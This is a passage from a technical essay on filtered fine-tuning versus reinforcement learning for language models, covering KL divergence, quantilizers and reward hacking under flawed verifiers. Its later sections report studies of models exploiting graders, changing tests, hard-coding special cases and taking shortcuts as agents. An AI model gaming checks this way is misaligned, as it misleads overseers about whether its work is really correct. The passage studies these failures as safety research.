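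Chen and colleagues' method provides more direct evidence for the value of failures, because it is supervised like filtering but trains on failed samples as well as successful ones. It scored 51.7% with 7 billion parameters and 59.2% with 32 billion, both about the same as DAPO. With the larger model, DAPO's advantage over filtering came mostly from hard problems. On the 2025 AIME, filtering scored 19.1% and DAPO 33.4%, while on the easier AMC competition filtering was slightly ahead. Chen and colleagues suggest that failures matter more for larger models. But their smaller model had extra mathematical pretraining and their larger one did not, so size may not explain the difference.

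In the simplest test, Carrino and colleagues set the weight of every below-average response in GRPO to zero and changed nothing else. Average accuracy fell from 37.3% to 35.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 20.1% to 19.8% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The smallest Qwen model fell from 25.6% to 17.0%, below its accuracy before training. Ordinary filtering, which kept the highest-scoring response to each prompt, lowered its accuracy even more. The filter apparently kept a response even when all eight were wrong, so some of the loss may come from training on wrong answers.

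Making more use of failed responses does not always help. Xiong and colleagues' version of REINFORCE, which gave successes a reward of 1 and failures a reward of −1, reached only 24.2% on Llama, less than filtering. Removing the prompts on which every response had failed produced the largest improvement. Training on such a prompt makes all four responses less likely but doesn't show the model what to write instead. Chen and colleagues likewise found that penalising wrong answers too strongly lowered accuracy.

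Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes mainly from ignoring prompts on which every sample failed. But subtracting each prompt's average reward also gives these prompts zero weight, and it didn't help in their experiment. Some of the improvement may therefore come from another effect of removing prompts, such as a change in the size of the updates.

### Why fresh samples help

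It is less obvious why fresh samples should help when the reward comes from a model trained on a fixed set of human preferences, since new samples add no information about what people want beyond those preferences. Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, compare two ways to use such data. The offline way trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses. The online way first trains a reward model on them, then uses it to rank the language model's new responses. They prove that both give the same result if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences and all training is exact.

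In practice, online training did better than offline training. Swamy and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same number of training steps in both cases, so that only the training data differed. GPT-4o chose the offline model's summaries over human-written ones 49.7% of the time, and the online model's 56.1% of the time. A second pass over the offline data raised the offline model's rate to 52.2%, while online training that started from the offline model reached 59.3% without any new human judgements.

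Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is often easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training then only has to find a policy that does well under that rule. Offline training has to search through all possible policies, including many that fit the data but don't correspond to any simple rule. The experiments gave evidence against several alternatives, such as the idea that online training merely stays closer to the original model, but could not rule them out completely.

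This explanation depends on having a judge for new responses, not on using a particular loss. By this standard, filtered fine-tuning is online if the developer samples again from the improved model and offline if they keep training on one old batch. The case for fresh samples is even stronger when a program checks the answers, because the program supplies new information with every response it marks, while a reward model can only apply what it learned from existing judgements.

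## How much optimization filtering applies

A developer who keeps sampling from the improved model can filter again and again, so training that looks mild in each round may still add up to strong selection. To compare filtering with policy gradients, we can treat optimization as selection and measure how far training has moved a policy from the base policy towards high reward. The usual measure is KL divergence:

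KL(π‖π₀) = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over responses y from π

The KL divergence of the trained policy π from the base policy π₀ measures how far training has moved the policy, in nats if the logarithm is natural. If every response that π produces is ten times as likely as it was under π₀, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.30 nats.

### A single round

After an exact round with a deterministic verifier, every passing response is 1/p times as likely as before, where p is the success rate, so the average logarithm of this ratio is log(1/p). That is 0.11 nats on a prompt with a success rate of 90%, 1.61 nats at 20% and 4.61 nats at 1%. Selection is therefore strongest on hard prompts, as long as the developer finds any correct responses to train on.

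The same argument gives log(1/q) for a filter that keeps the top fraction q of responses to each prompt. Keeping the top 10% moves the policy by 2.30 nats, whether the prompt is easy or hard.

Another common recipe draws n responses and trains on the best one. Give each possible response a rank u, equal to the share of the base policy's responses that score below it. The base policy's samples then have ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. A sample with rank u is the best of the batch if the other n − 1 all rank lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n samples can be the best one, so training makes a response with rank u more likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n samples, log u averages −1/n, so

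KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Keeping the best of 10 samples therefore moves the policy by only 1.40 nats. It selects less strongly than keeping the top 10% because, in 35% of batches (0.9¹⁰), none of the ten samples is in the base policy's top 10%, but the best one still goes into the training set. Larger batches reduce this problem. Keeping the ten best of 100 samples moves the policy by about 2.0 nats.

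Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is exact in the idealised case above, where no two samples tie. If rewards have no ties and no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 10 and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0002 nats, so the formula works well for long responses with finely graded scores.

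The formula for how far best-of-n sampling moves a policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, can be far too high for short answers. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The policy can't move by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, no matter how many samples a developer draws, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. The formula also overstates the movement when rewards are tied. If a verifier passes half of all responses and the developer picks one of the passes at random, the best of 10 moves the policy by about 0.69 nats, not 1.40.

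### How rounds add up

Suppose a developer runs five rounds of filtering and keeps the top 10% of responses in each. If each round is exact, it makes the surviving responses ten times as likely. After five rounds, they are 100,000 times as likely as at the start, a shift of 11.5 nats. The final policy produces only responses that ranked in the top 0.001% of the base policy's output.

Finding one such response directly would take about 100,000 samples on average. Over five rounds of 100 samples per prompt, the developer draws only 500. This saving depends on generalisation, because a model that only memorised the ten examples kept from each round would produce nothing better in the next. To the extent that the model learns what the good examples have in common, repeated filtering can produce responses that a single batch would be very unlikely to contain.

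Best-of-n selection also compounds, and its total KL divergence is more than the sum of the divergences of the separate rounds. If ten samples are each distributed like the best of ten, the best of them is distributed like the best of 100. Five rounds of best-of-ten are therefore equivalent to the best of 100,000, which has a divergence of 10.5 nats, while five times the single-round divergence of 1.40 nats is 7.0. For top-fraction filtering, the divergences add exactly, because each round multiplies the probability of every surviving response by the same number.

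All of this requires a score that still separates good responses from better ones. With a deterministic pass-or-fail verifier, the success rate on a prompt is 100% after one exact round, so a second round adds log(1/1) = 0. (If passing depends partly on luck, further rounds do continue to select.)

| Exact filter | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 10% | 2.30 nats | 11.5 nats |
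| Keep the best of 10 | 1.40 nats | 10.5 nats |
| Deterministic verifier, 10% success rate at first | 2.30 nats | 2.30 nats |

### The smallest move that guarantees success

A policy gradient can reach a 100% success rate as well, but, as Kruszewski and colleagues point out, no method can do so with a smaller KL divergence than exact filtering. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a short proof. Let ρ be any policy that always passes, and let π₊ be the base policy conditioned on success. For every passing response, π₀ = p × π₊. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

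KL(ρ‖π₀) = KL(ρ‖π₊) + log(1/p)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The left side is therefore smallest when ρ is π₊, where it equals log(1/p).

In the earlier example, where the base policy writes one correct solution 16% of the time and another 4% of the time, exact filtering moves the policy by log 5, or 1.61 nats. A policy that always wrote the first solution would have moved by 1.83 nats, and one that always wrote the second by 3.22 nats. All three policies have the same success rate. If policy-gradient training narrows a model down to a few correct solutions, it has moved the model further from the base policy than it needed to for that success rate.

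Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning to limit this movement. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where β is the price of each nat. The best policy for this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check this by solving the formula for r(y) and putting the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π = π*.

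With a pass-or-fail reward, the penalised optimum lies between the base policy and the filtered one. If the base policy succeeds 20% of the time, the optimum succeeds 40% of the time when β = 1 and 93% when β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base policy conditioned on success. Exact filtering and lightly penalised reinforcement learning therefore have nearly the same target when a deterministic verifier supplies the reward.

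Their targets differ much more when the reward is a graded score. A filter treats all responses above its cut-off alike, while the penalised optimum gives more weight to higher scores. With β = 0.1, each extra point of score multiplies a response's probability relative to the base policy by a further e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Without any penalty, the optimal policy always produces the highest-scoring response. If that response has 200 tokens and the base policy gives each a probability of 0.6, the optimal policy is about 100 nats from the base policy, much further than five rounds of keeping the top 10% would move it. Real training stops well before that point, but a policy gradient can move further than filtering within a single training run.

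### How far trained models have moved

Shenfeld and colleagues use the name "RL's Razor" for the idea that, among the many policies that solve a task, reinforcement learning on fresh samples tends to find one close to the base model. They prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards and under certain conditions, a policy gradient leads to the smallest-KL solution the model can represent. Neural networks don't generally meet these conditions, as they acknowledge, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

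One study trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. With GRPO and no KL penalty, the model learned the new tasks and lost almost nothing on those benchmarks. It reached similar accuracy on the new tasks with supervised training, but only by losing other abilities. The supervised training answers for mathematics and chemistry came from other models.

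A further test on the chemistry questions is more relevant to filtering because one method trained only on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh as training went on. At the same accuracy, this method moved the model about as little as GRPO did and caused about as little forgetting. Two methods that used fixed answers from elsewhere moved the model much further, although one of them also trained on incorrect answers. Fresh samples therefore seem to explain the small movement better than training on incorrect answers does.

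These measurements are not comparable with log(1/p) because they reverse the direction of the KL divergence. They average log(π₀/π) over the base model's responses, which gives a large value if the trained model has almost stopped writing something the base model often wrote. After an exact round, this reversed divergence is infinite whenever p is below 1, because failures have zero probability. For the best of n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of n − 1 − log n, which is 6.7 nats for n = 10, compared with 1.40 in the usual direction.

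Shenfeld and colleagues found that this reversed divergence, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models and 96% in a small image task, where the network had to answer with any digit of the same parity as a handwritten one. For the image task, they also calculated which supervised training labels would stay closest to the base policy while always being correct. Leaving aside the infinite term for wrong answers, these labels follow the base policy conditioned on success, which is also the target of exact filtering. Training on them caused even less forgetting than GRPO.

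Ordinary filtered fine-tuning of a language model can fall far short of this ideal. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) drew five responses per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them twice. They compared this with GRPO and with supervised training on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. The table gives the reversed KL divergence, estimated from 100 test examples in each case.

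| Model and task | Filtering, one batch | Another model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 52.4 | 61.1 | 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 | 48.4 | 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | 796.7 | 1,254.7 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 25.0 | 47.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 896.1 | 846.6 | 34.9 |

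Training on one batch of filtered samples moved the models 7 to 26 times as far as GRPO did. This is consistent with the smallest-move proof because the proof is about the exact filtered distribution, which a handful of examples per prompt represents poorly. Repeated training on those examples at a high learning rate can make their particular wording more likely at the expense of everything else. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

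GRPO used a KL penalty with β = 0.05 in these runs, which may have lowered its figures. At that value, the penalty hardly changes the optimum for a pass-or-fail reward, though it can still slow the model's movement during training. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except for Llama models on instruction following.

Generating fresh samples made the larger difference. When the Qwen models generated a new batch before each pass, filtered fine-tuning matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Sampling before every update, as REINFORCE does, also kept forgetting low in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But on arithmetic puzzles REINFORCE gained only 7.5 percentage points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO, so a small change from the original model can also mean that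 the model has learned little.

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, a weaker link than Shenfeld and colleagues found. After training on general knowledge, for example, the filtered Llama model had a smaller KL divergence than the one trained on another model's answers, but its average accuracy on other tasks fell more, by 34.6 percentage points compared with 28.9.

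Changes to the supervised loss also affect how far the model moves from the original. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions and tracked the probabilities it gave to the tokens of unseen answers. When they weighted each training token by its current probability under the model, the correlation with the original probabilities quickly fell to about 0.8, which was more drift than ordinary supervised training caused. Weighting by the original model's probabilities instead avoided the feedback loop that *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes.

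### A limit on unintended costs

KL divergence is an average, but a filter also limits how much more likely any single response can become. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this fact in a 2016 paper on *quantilizers*. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. *Explained simply quantilizers*, a LessWrong forum discussion, describes a practical version that samples from a language model and rejects responses that score below a cut-off. One round of top-fraction filtering, if exact, trains a model to behave the same way.

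Suppose each response has some cost C(y) that the reward ignores, and that this cost is never negative. An exact filter gives every response at most 1/q times its old probability. If we multiply each probability by the cost and add up the results, we get

average cost after filtering ≤ (1/q) × average cost before

For example, if one in 1,000 of a model's programs has a serious security flaw, at most one in 100 will have it after an exact round that keeps the top 10%, however badly the developer chose the reward. The rate reaches one in 100 only if every flawed program ranks in the top 10%. Filtering with a verifier multiplies the rate by at most 1/p, so the guarantee is weakest on the hardest prompts. Taking the best of n multiplies it by at most n, because n × uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n. The best of 10 and the top 10% therefore have the same worst-case guarantee, although the best of 10 moves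 the policy less on average.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no strategy can offer a better guarantee than quantilization if we know only that costs are non-negative and have a low average under the base policy. If a strategy makes some response t times as likely, all of the hidden cost might come from that response, and the average cost would then rise by a factor of t. If t is the largest increase we will accept, keeping the top 1/t of responses gives the highest score.

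The guarantee depends on costs being non-negative. Without that condition, the base policy's average cost could be low only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and a filter might keep the harms and discard the benefits. Carey shows that when the hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the base distribution keeps a guarantee.

Each round that keeps the top 10% also weakens the bound by multiplying it by ten. In the security flaw example, the bound reaches 100% after three rounds and no longer rules anything out. This is the worst case. If the flaw is unrelated to the reward, exact filtering leaves its frequency unchanged, however many rounds there are.

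Filtering each step of a task separately has a similar effect. If an agent takes 20 steps and keeps the top half of its options at each one, a complete trajectory can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. Filtering whole trajectories once, keeping the top half, at most doubles the probability of any one of them. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, accordingly notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps, but replaces the general unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward function.

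### Small moves with large effects

A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection than a limit on how much the probability of each response can rise. Suppose a base policy deletes a user's files once in a billion responses, and training raises this to once in 100 while leaving the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. Deletion is now ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.15 nats. An exact filter with the same KL divergence keeps the top 86% of responses and can raise the probability of any of them by at most 16%.

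A large move can also be harmless. If a model used to choose evenly among ten equivalent greetings and now always uses the same one, it has moved by 2.30 nats, the same distance as if it had learned to write only its top 10% of responses. Interpreting a KL divergence therefore requires knowing what changed. Two models at the same distance from the base policy may differ greatly in how much reward they have gained and how much they exploit errors in that reward.

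The quantilizer bound applies to the exact filtered distribution, which weakens it in practice. Carey points out that a trained quantilizer has only samples from the base distribution and only approximates its target. A network that memorises one correct response can raise that response's probability by far more than a factor of 1/q, and ordinary next-token training doesn't prevent this. A developer can compare the probabilities of sampled responses before and after training, but the sample is unlikely to include the rare response that matters most.

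None of these formulas limits what a model does on prompts outside the training set. For example, a filter that selects arithmetic answers doesn't constrain conversation, even though the same network produces both. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model initially won 41.6% of chat comparisons against GPT-4. It won none after supervised training on arithmetic puzzles and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles.

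## Flawed rewards and the claim that filtered training is safer

The rewards developers use in practice have flaws. Software tests may miss some inputs, and a reward model may give extra points for confident wording. *Reward hacking* means earning reward through such a flaw without doing the intended task, and an *exploit* is a response that does so. One argument for filtered training and reward-token conditioning is that they are less prone to reward hacking than policy gradients, because they imitate existing behaviour and only shift it towards the better examples.

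### Staying near familiar behaviour

Suppose a coding model learns from the work of human programmers, who rarely delete a failing test, and the reward is the share of tests that pass. Deleting a failing test would raise the reward, but a model that imitates the highest-scoring human work will still rarely do it, because the examples reflect a norm that the reward leaves out. A model that tries whatever raises the reward lacks this protection. A model trained on fixed recordings also can't do damage by experimenting during training.

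The remaining protection depends on how the developer asks for a high reward. A fixed target, such as a score of 100, doesn't push the model to exceed it. A percentile target, such as the top 10% of recent samples, rises as the model improves. Exponential weighting multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), as in the optimum of penalised reinforcement learning, and can push the model much harder toward high rewards.

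For example, suppose the base policy produces an exploit once in a million responses, and the exploit scores 2 points higher than every other response. With β = 0.1, one exact round of exponential weighting makes the exploit about 485 million times as likely relative to the other responses, so the model produces almost nothing else. One round of filtering that keeps the top 10% of responses raises the exploit's frequency only to one in 100,000.

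Percentile filtering may spread new bad behaviour slowly enough for people to notice and correct it, but the time to do so can be short. The exploit becomes ten times as common each round, so it reaches 0.1% of responses after three rounds, 10% after five and 100% after six. A developer who reads 1,000 random responses after each round would probably see it by the third or fourth, leaving only two or three rounds to act. An exploit that starts at one in 100 responses reaches 100% in two rounds. The developer also has to recognise the exploit, which may look like good work.

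A developer can slow the exploit's spread by always taking half of the training data from the original human examples. The share of responses that use the exploit then grows about fivefold per round and levels off at half, but the mixing also holds back genuine improvements.

The argument has other weak points. A model may behave in new ways on unfamiliar inputs, even if it imitates well on familiar ones. Harmful behaviour can also be very close to normal behaviour, since a command that deletes the wrong folder may differ from a harmless one by a single token. And we can't tell from good imitation what kind of computation produces it.

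Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make a broader version of the case in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a predictor of what people would observe in the world, and propose getting useful work from it by carefully choosing the conditions for its predictions. For instance, a user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later. They consider this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from such models, partly because prediction is a simple objective. In their view, fine-tuning can also impose a condition. In filtered fine-tuning, the condition is that the response passed the filter.

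Hubinger and colleagues also describe the main weakness of this approach: a developer can only condition on observations. If a camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault, the condition "the camera shows the diamond" is also met if a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the camera. Similarly, "the tests passed" can be true because someone altered the tests. They also worry that a model may end up predicting the output of another AI system, possibly a malign one, without anyone noticing. Asking for a very high reward makes this more likely if AI systems produced most of the best examples.

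### Where the selection comes from

A developer who avoids reinforcement learning still has to select for useful behaviour, and has to specify that behaviour somehow, whether through prompts, examples, a filter or a reward. With less selection, the developer may need a more capable model to do the same job, and greater capability brings its own risks.

For a single prompt, filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples updates the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, so calling it imitation rather than reinforcement learning doesn't make it safer.

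The freedom the reward leaves the agent probably matters more. If an agent earns a reward only for the final result of a long task, any route to that result counts, including ones nobody foresaw. If a person reads the whole run and judges whether each step was sensible, fewer strange routes will score well. Policy gradient training with that kind of supervision could be safer than filtered training that checks only the result. Rewards for distant results are hard to learn from, because an untrained model almost never earns them, but a capable language model starts out with enough knowledge to find unusual routes.

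### One round with a flawed checker

Repeated grading doesn't remove systematic errors. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found such an error in a benchmark where models write small video games and an AI judge scores how they look. Replacing plain coloured shapes with real artwork multiplied the judge's art score by 1.8, with no change to the game's code. Randomly chosen pictures raised the score as much as relevant ones. The judge's scores for the same image varied by less than 0.01, so averaging several scores would not have removed the error.

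With a pass-or-fail checker, an exact round treats exploits and correct responses the same way. Suppose the base policy's responses to a hard prompt are correct 5% of the time, exploits 5% of the time, and failures otherwise. After one exact round, half of the responses are correct and half are exploits. If the checker passes every correct response, an exact round cannot lower the share of correct responses on a training prompt, because it divides that share by the pass rate, which is at most 1.

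Exploits can still become much more common overall. Suppose half of the prompts are like this one, and on the other half the base policy is correct 90% of the time and never produces an exploit. One exact round raises the overall share of correct responses from 47.5% to 75% and the share of exploits from 2.5% to 25%. The developer now sees a 100% pass rate, although a quarter of the responses are wrong.

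A policy gradient lacks even the guarantee that correctness won't fall. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that it can raise the pass rate while lowering the share of correct responses. Let q be the share of exploits among passing responses. They prove that q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here H is exploits, G is correct responses and N is failures. Each s is the gradient of the log of its group's total probability. The first term is positive if the changes that favor correct responses over failures also favor exploits over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the gradients stay the same, so exploits can make further exploits more likely.

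In a simple model with one possible response of each kind and one adjustable number for each, the condition reduces to 2q − 1 > 0, so exploits increase relative to correct responses whenever they make up more than half of the passing responses. If 10% of responses are initially correct, 80% are exploits and 10% are failures, a policy gradient at first lowers the correct share, whereas an exact round of filtering raises it to 11%.

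This advantage of filtering holds only for exact filtering of one batch. If a developer draws fresh samples before every small update, training follows the same path as the policy gradient and the guarantee no longer holds.

More data from the same checker can't reveal the problem either. Moya and colleagues compare two cases with the same checker, one where every passing response is correct and another where some are exploits. The checker gives the same marks in both, so the samples, rewards and gradients are the same, and no monitor that relies on them alone can tell the cases apart. The same reasoning applies to filtered training. A developer needs other information about correctness to reduce exploits reliably without losing correct responses. Moya and colleagues use audits that determine whether selected passing responses are correct. In their experiments, including one with a language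 model, a correction based on these audits reduced exploits and raised correctness.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much wrongly accepted responses harm filtered fine-tuning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems and varied the share that passed every test.

| Correct share of the filtered samples | Gain on new problems, percentage points |
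|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct samples, and the model improved even when three quarters of the samples were wrong. In a related experiment with a fixed training set size, letting wrong solutions make up a quarter of the set lowered performance by 1.58 points. Rejecting three quarters of the correct solutions made no measurable difference, which supports the use of strict filters.

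With GRPO, wrongly rejecting correct solutions did more damage to training, because GRPO pushes the model away from solutions that a filter would discard. Wrongly rejecting a quarter of the correct solutions lowered the true score of the model's training responses from 0.696 to 0.608. On new problems, the difference between the two kinds of error was too uncertain to tell which was worse.

The wrong solutions in these experiments were ordinary failures, which probably have little in common. Exploits may do more harm because they often share a trick that a model can learn and reuse.

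*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that heavy sampling makes such a trick more likely to enter the training set. A trick with a one-in-1,000 chance per sample has less than a 1% chance of appearing in eight samples but a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000.

### Many rounds with a flawed score

The guarantee that correctness won't fall doesn't apply to graded scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-n selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct responses and the highest-scoring wrong ones. When scores follow bell curves, selection can reduce correctness if the scores of wrong responses vary widely.

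Suppose half of a model's responses are correct. Correct responses have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Keeping the top 40% by score raises the correct share from 50% to 62%, but keeping the top 10% lowers it to 42%. Applying the 10% filter a second time leaves the top 1% of the original responses, and only 4% of those are correct. Each response always receives the same score, so these changes are not due to luck.

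Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of this effect. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and they called its scores the gold reward. It labelled the data for training smaller reward models, the proxies. They then selected responses with a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that

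best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. Five exact rounds of keeping the top 10% would move a policy 11.5 nats, so selection that looks moderate in each round can exceed the strongest selection they tested.

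Gao and colleagues' comparison of methods gives little support to the idea that selection is inherently safer. PPO moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so they warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. At the same proxy score, the two methods' results were more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak in gold reward. However, best-of-n here only selected responses without training a model on them, so the comparison doesn't cover the errors that filtered training adds.

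The amount of preference data also limits how much selection is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the bound

true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2ρM)))

K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, σ is the spread of the true reward, and ρ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful KL divergence therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. Each exact round that keeps the top 10% adds log 10 nats, so making use of one more round takes roughly ten times as many comparisons.

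Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship using a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The relationship accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that over-optimization under best-of-n was more apparent with less training data and with noisy labels. A softer form of selection kept the true reward near its peak if the developer chose the selection strength well.

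Updating the reward model between rounds can reduce over-optimization. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimization shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true reward, though improvements began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the base policy was the most robust option, but it limited how far the policy could improve. Filtered training often restarts from the base model too, as *STaR* did. But the new training samples come from the improved model, so the restarted model can learn any exploits they contain.

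Filtering can work well over several rounds when the checker is strict. Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds on the video game task and kept only projects that launched without errors. The launch rate on new kinds of game rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. According to a separate judge not used in training, the number of games that both launched and followed their brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 attempts. The model clearly improved at the real task, but the launch rate, which served as the reward, grew faster. If the two sets of figures describe comparable samples, the share of launching games that followed their brief fell from about 57% to 34%.

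A penalty for moving away from the base policy is another way to keep behaviour familiar. In experiments from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a coding model trained by reinforcement learning exploited its grader in 49.8% of responses under the prompt used in training. A stronger KL penalty reduced the hacking, but largely by preventing learning, as accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. A more targeted version, which limited changes only under a default prompt while the model trained under a different one, suppressed the hacking and kept the gains from training.

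Developers may not notice when repeated training goes wrong. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's corrections of answers that a checker had rejected. The checker's estimate of the error rate in answers delivered to users stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single run, and it did not train on accepted samples as filtering does, but a filter would also miss the errors that its checker accepts. The checker missed a larger share of stronger models' errors, accepting 12% of wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% from one with 14 billion. If training makes a model's mistakes similarly harder to spot, a fixed checker will become less reliable over successive rounds.

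### Habits that pass a filter on answers

Even when the final answer is checked perfectly, a model can learn unwanted habits from the reasoning that precedes it. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, demonstrated this with GPT-4o-mini on simple coding problems. Each problem had several tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that test's input as a special case.

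The experiment had three steps:

1. The model received a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this meant adding special cases. It did so 28% of the time.
2. From ten responses per problem, the researchers selected honest solutions. They removed any remaining hacks with a language model judge and checked the data by hand, which left 146 examples.
3. They trained the model on these honest solutions, but without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking.

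On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the system prompt in the training data, the hacking rate fell. Filtering alone therefore reduced hacking, as intended, and removing the prompt reversed that effect.

The reasoning in the training examples is a likely explanation. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. By training on these examples without the prompt, the researchers taught the model to think about the tests even when not asked to. They did not train a model on the answers alone, which would have tested this explanation more directly.

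The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on hidden features that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up from its own text.

Azarbal and colleagues tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack rewards today. But developers often sample with extra guidance and then leave it out of the training data, as *STaR* did with its hints. The examples then come from a different distribution than the model would produce without the guidance, so the guarantees for an exact round don't apply. The procedure can also reduce misbehaviour. In later work on what she calls recontextualization, Azarbal samples responses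 with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a more tolerant prompt.

The evidence that traits spread through data with no visible connection to them is weaker. Researchers reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it depended heavily on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, and disappeared when all of the model's parameters were trained. It also depended on using similar prompts in training and testing. So hidden transmission seems a less serious concern for filtered training than traits spreading through reasoning that a developer could have read.

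Training on harmless examples can also unexpectedly worsen or reduce a model's misbehaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that sometimes gave harmful advice nobody had asked for. Fine-tuning it on benign human-written data made this fault worse. In another experiment, training on a small number of correct examples suppressed the broad misbehaviour that training on insecure code had caused.

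### Agents and shortcuts to success

Agents have more ways to cheat than models that only write text. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several for software repair, including looking up the original fix, reading leaked information about it, and changing the tests. The final code may even be correct, so a filter that checks only the result will accept the run, and training on it will teach the next model to take the same shortcut.

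Such filters are in use today. *Marathoner*, for example, gave its teacher's agents network access while they worked. Legitimate tasks often require network access, but it also makes existing solutions easier to find.

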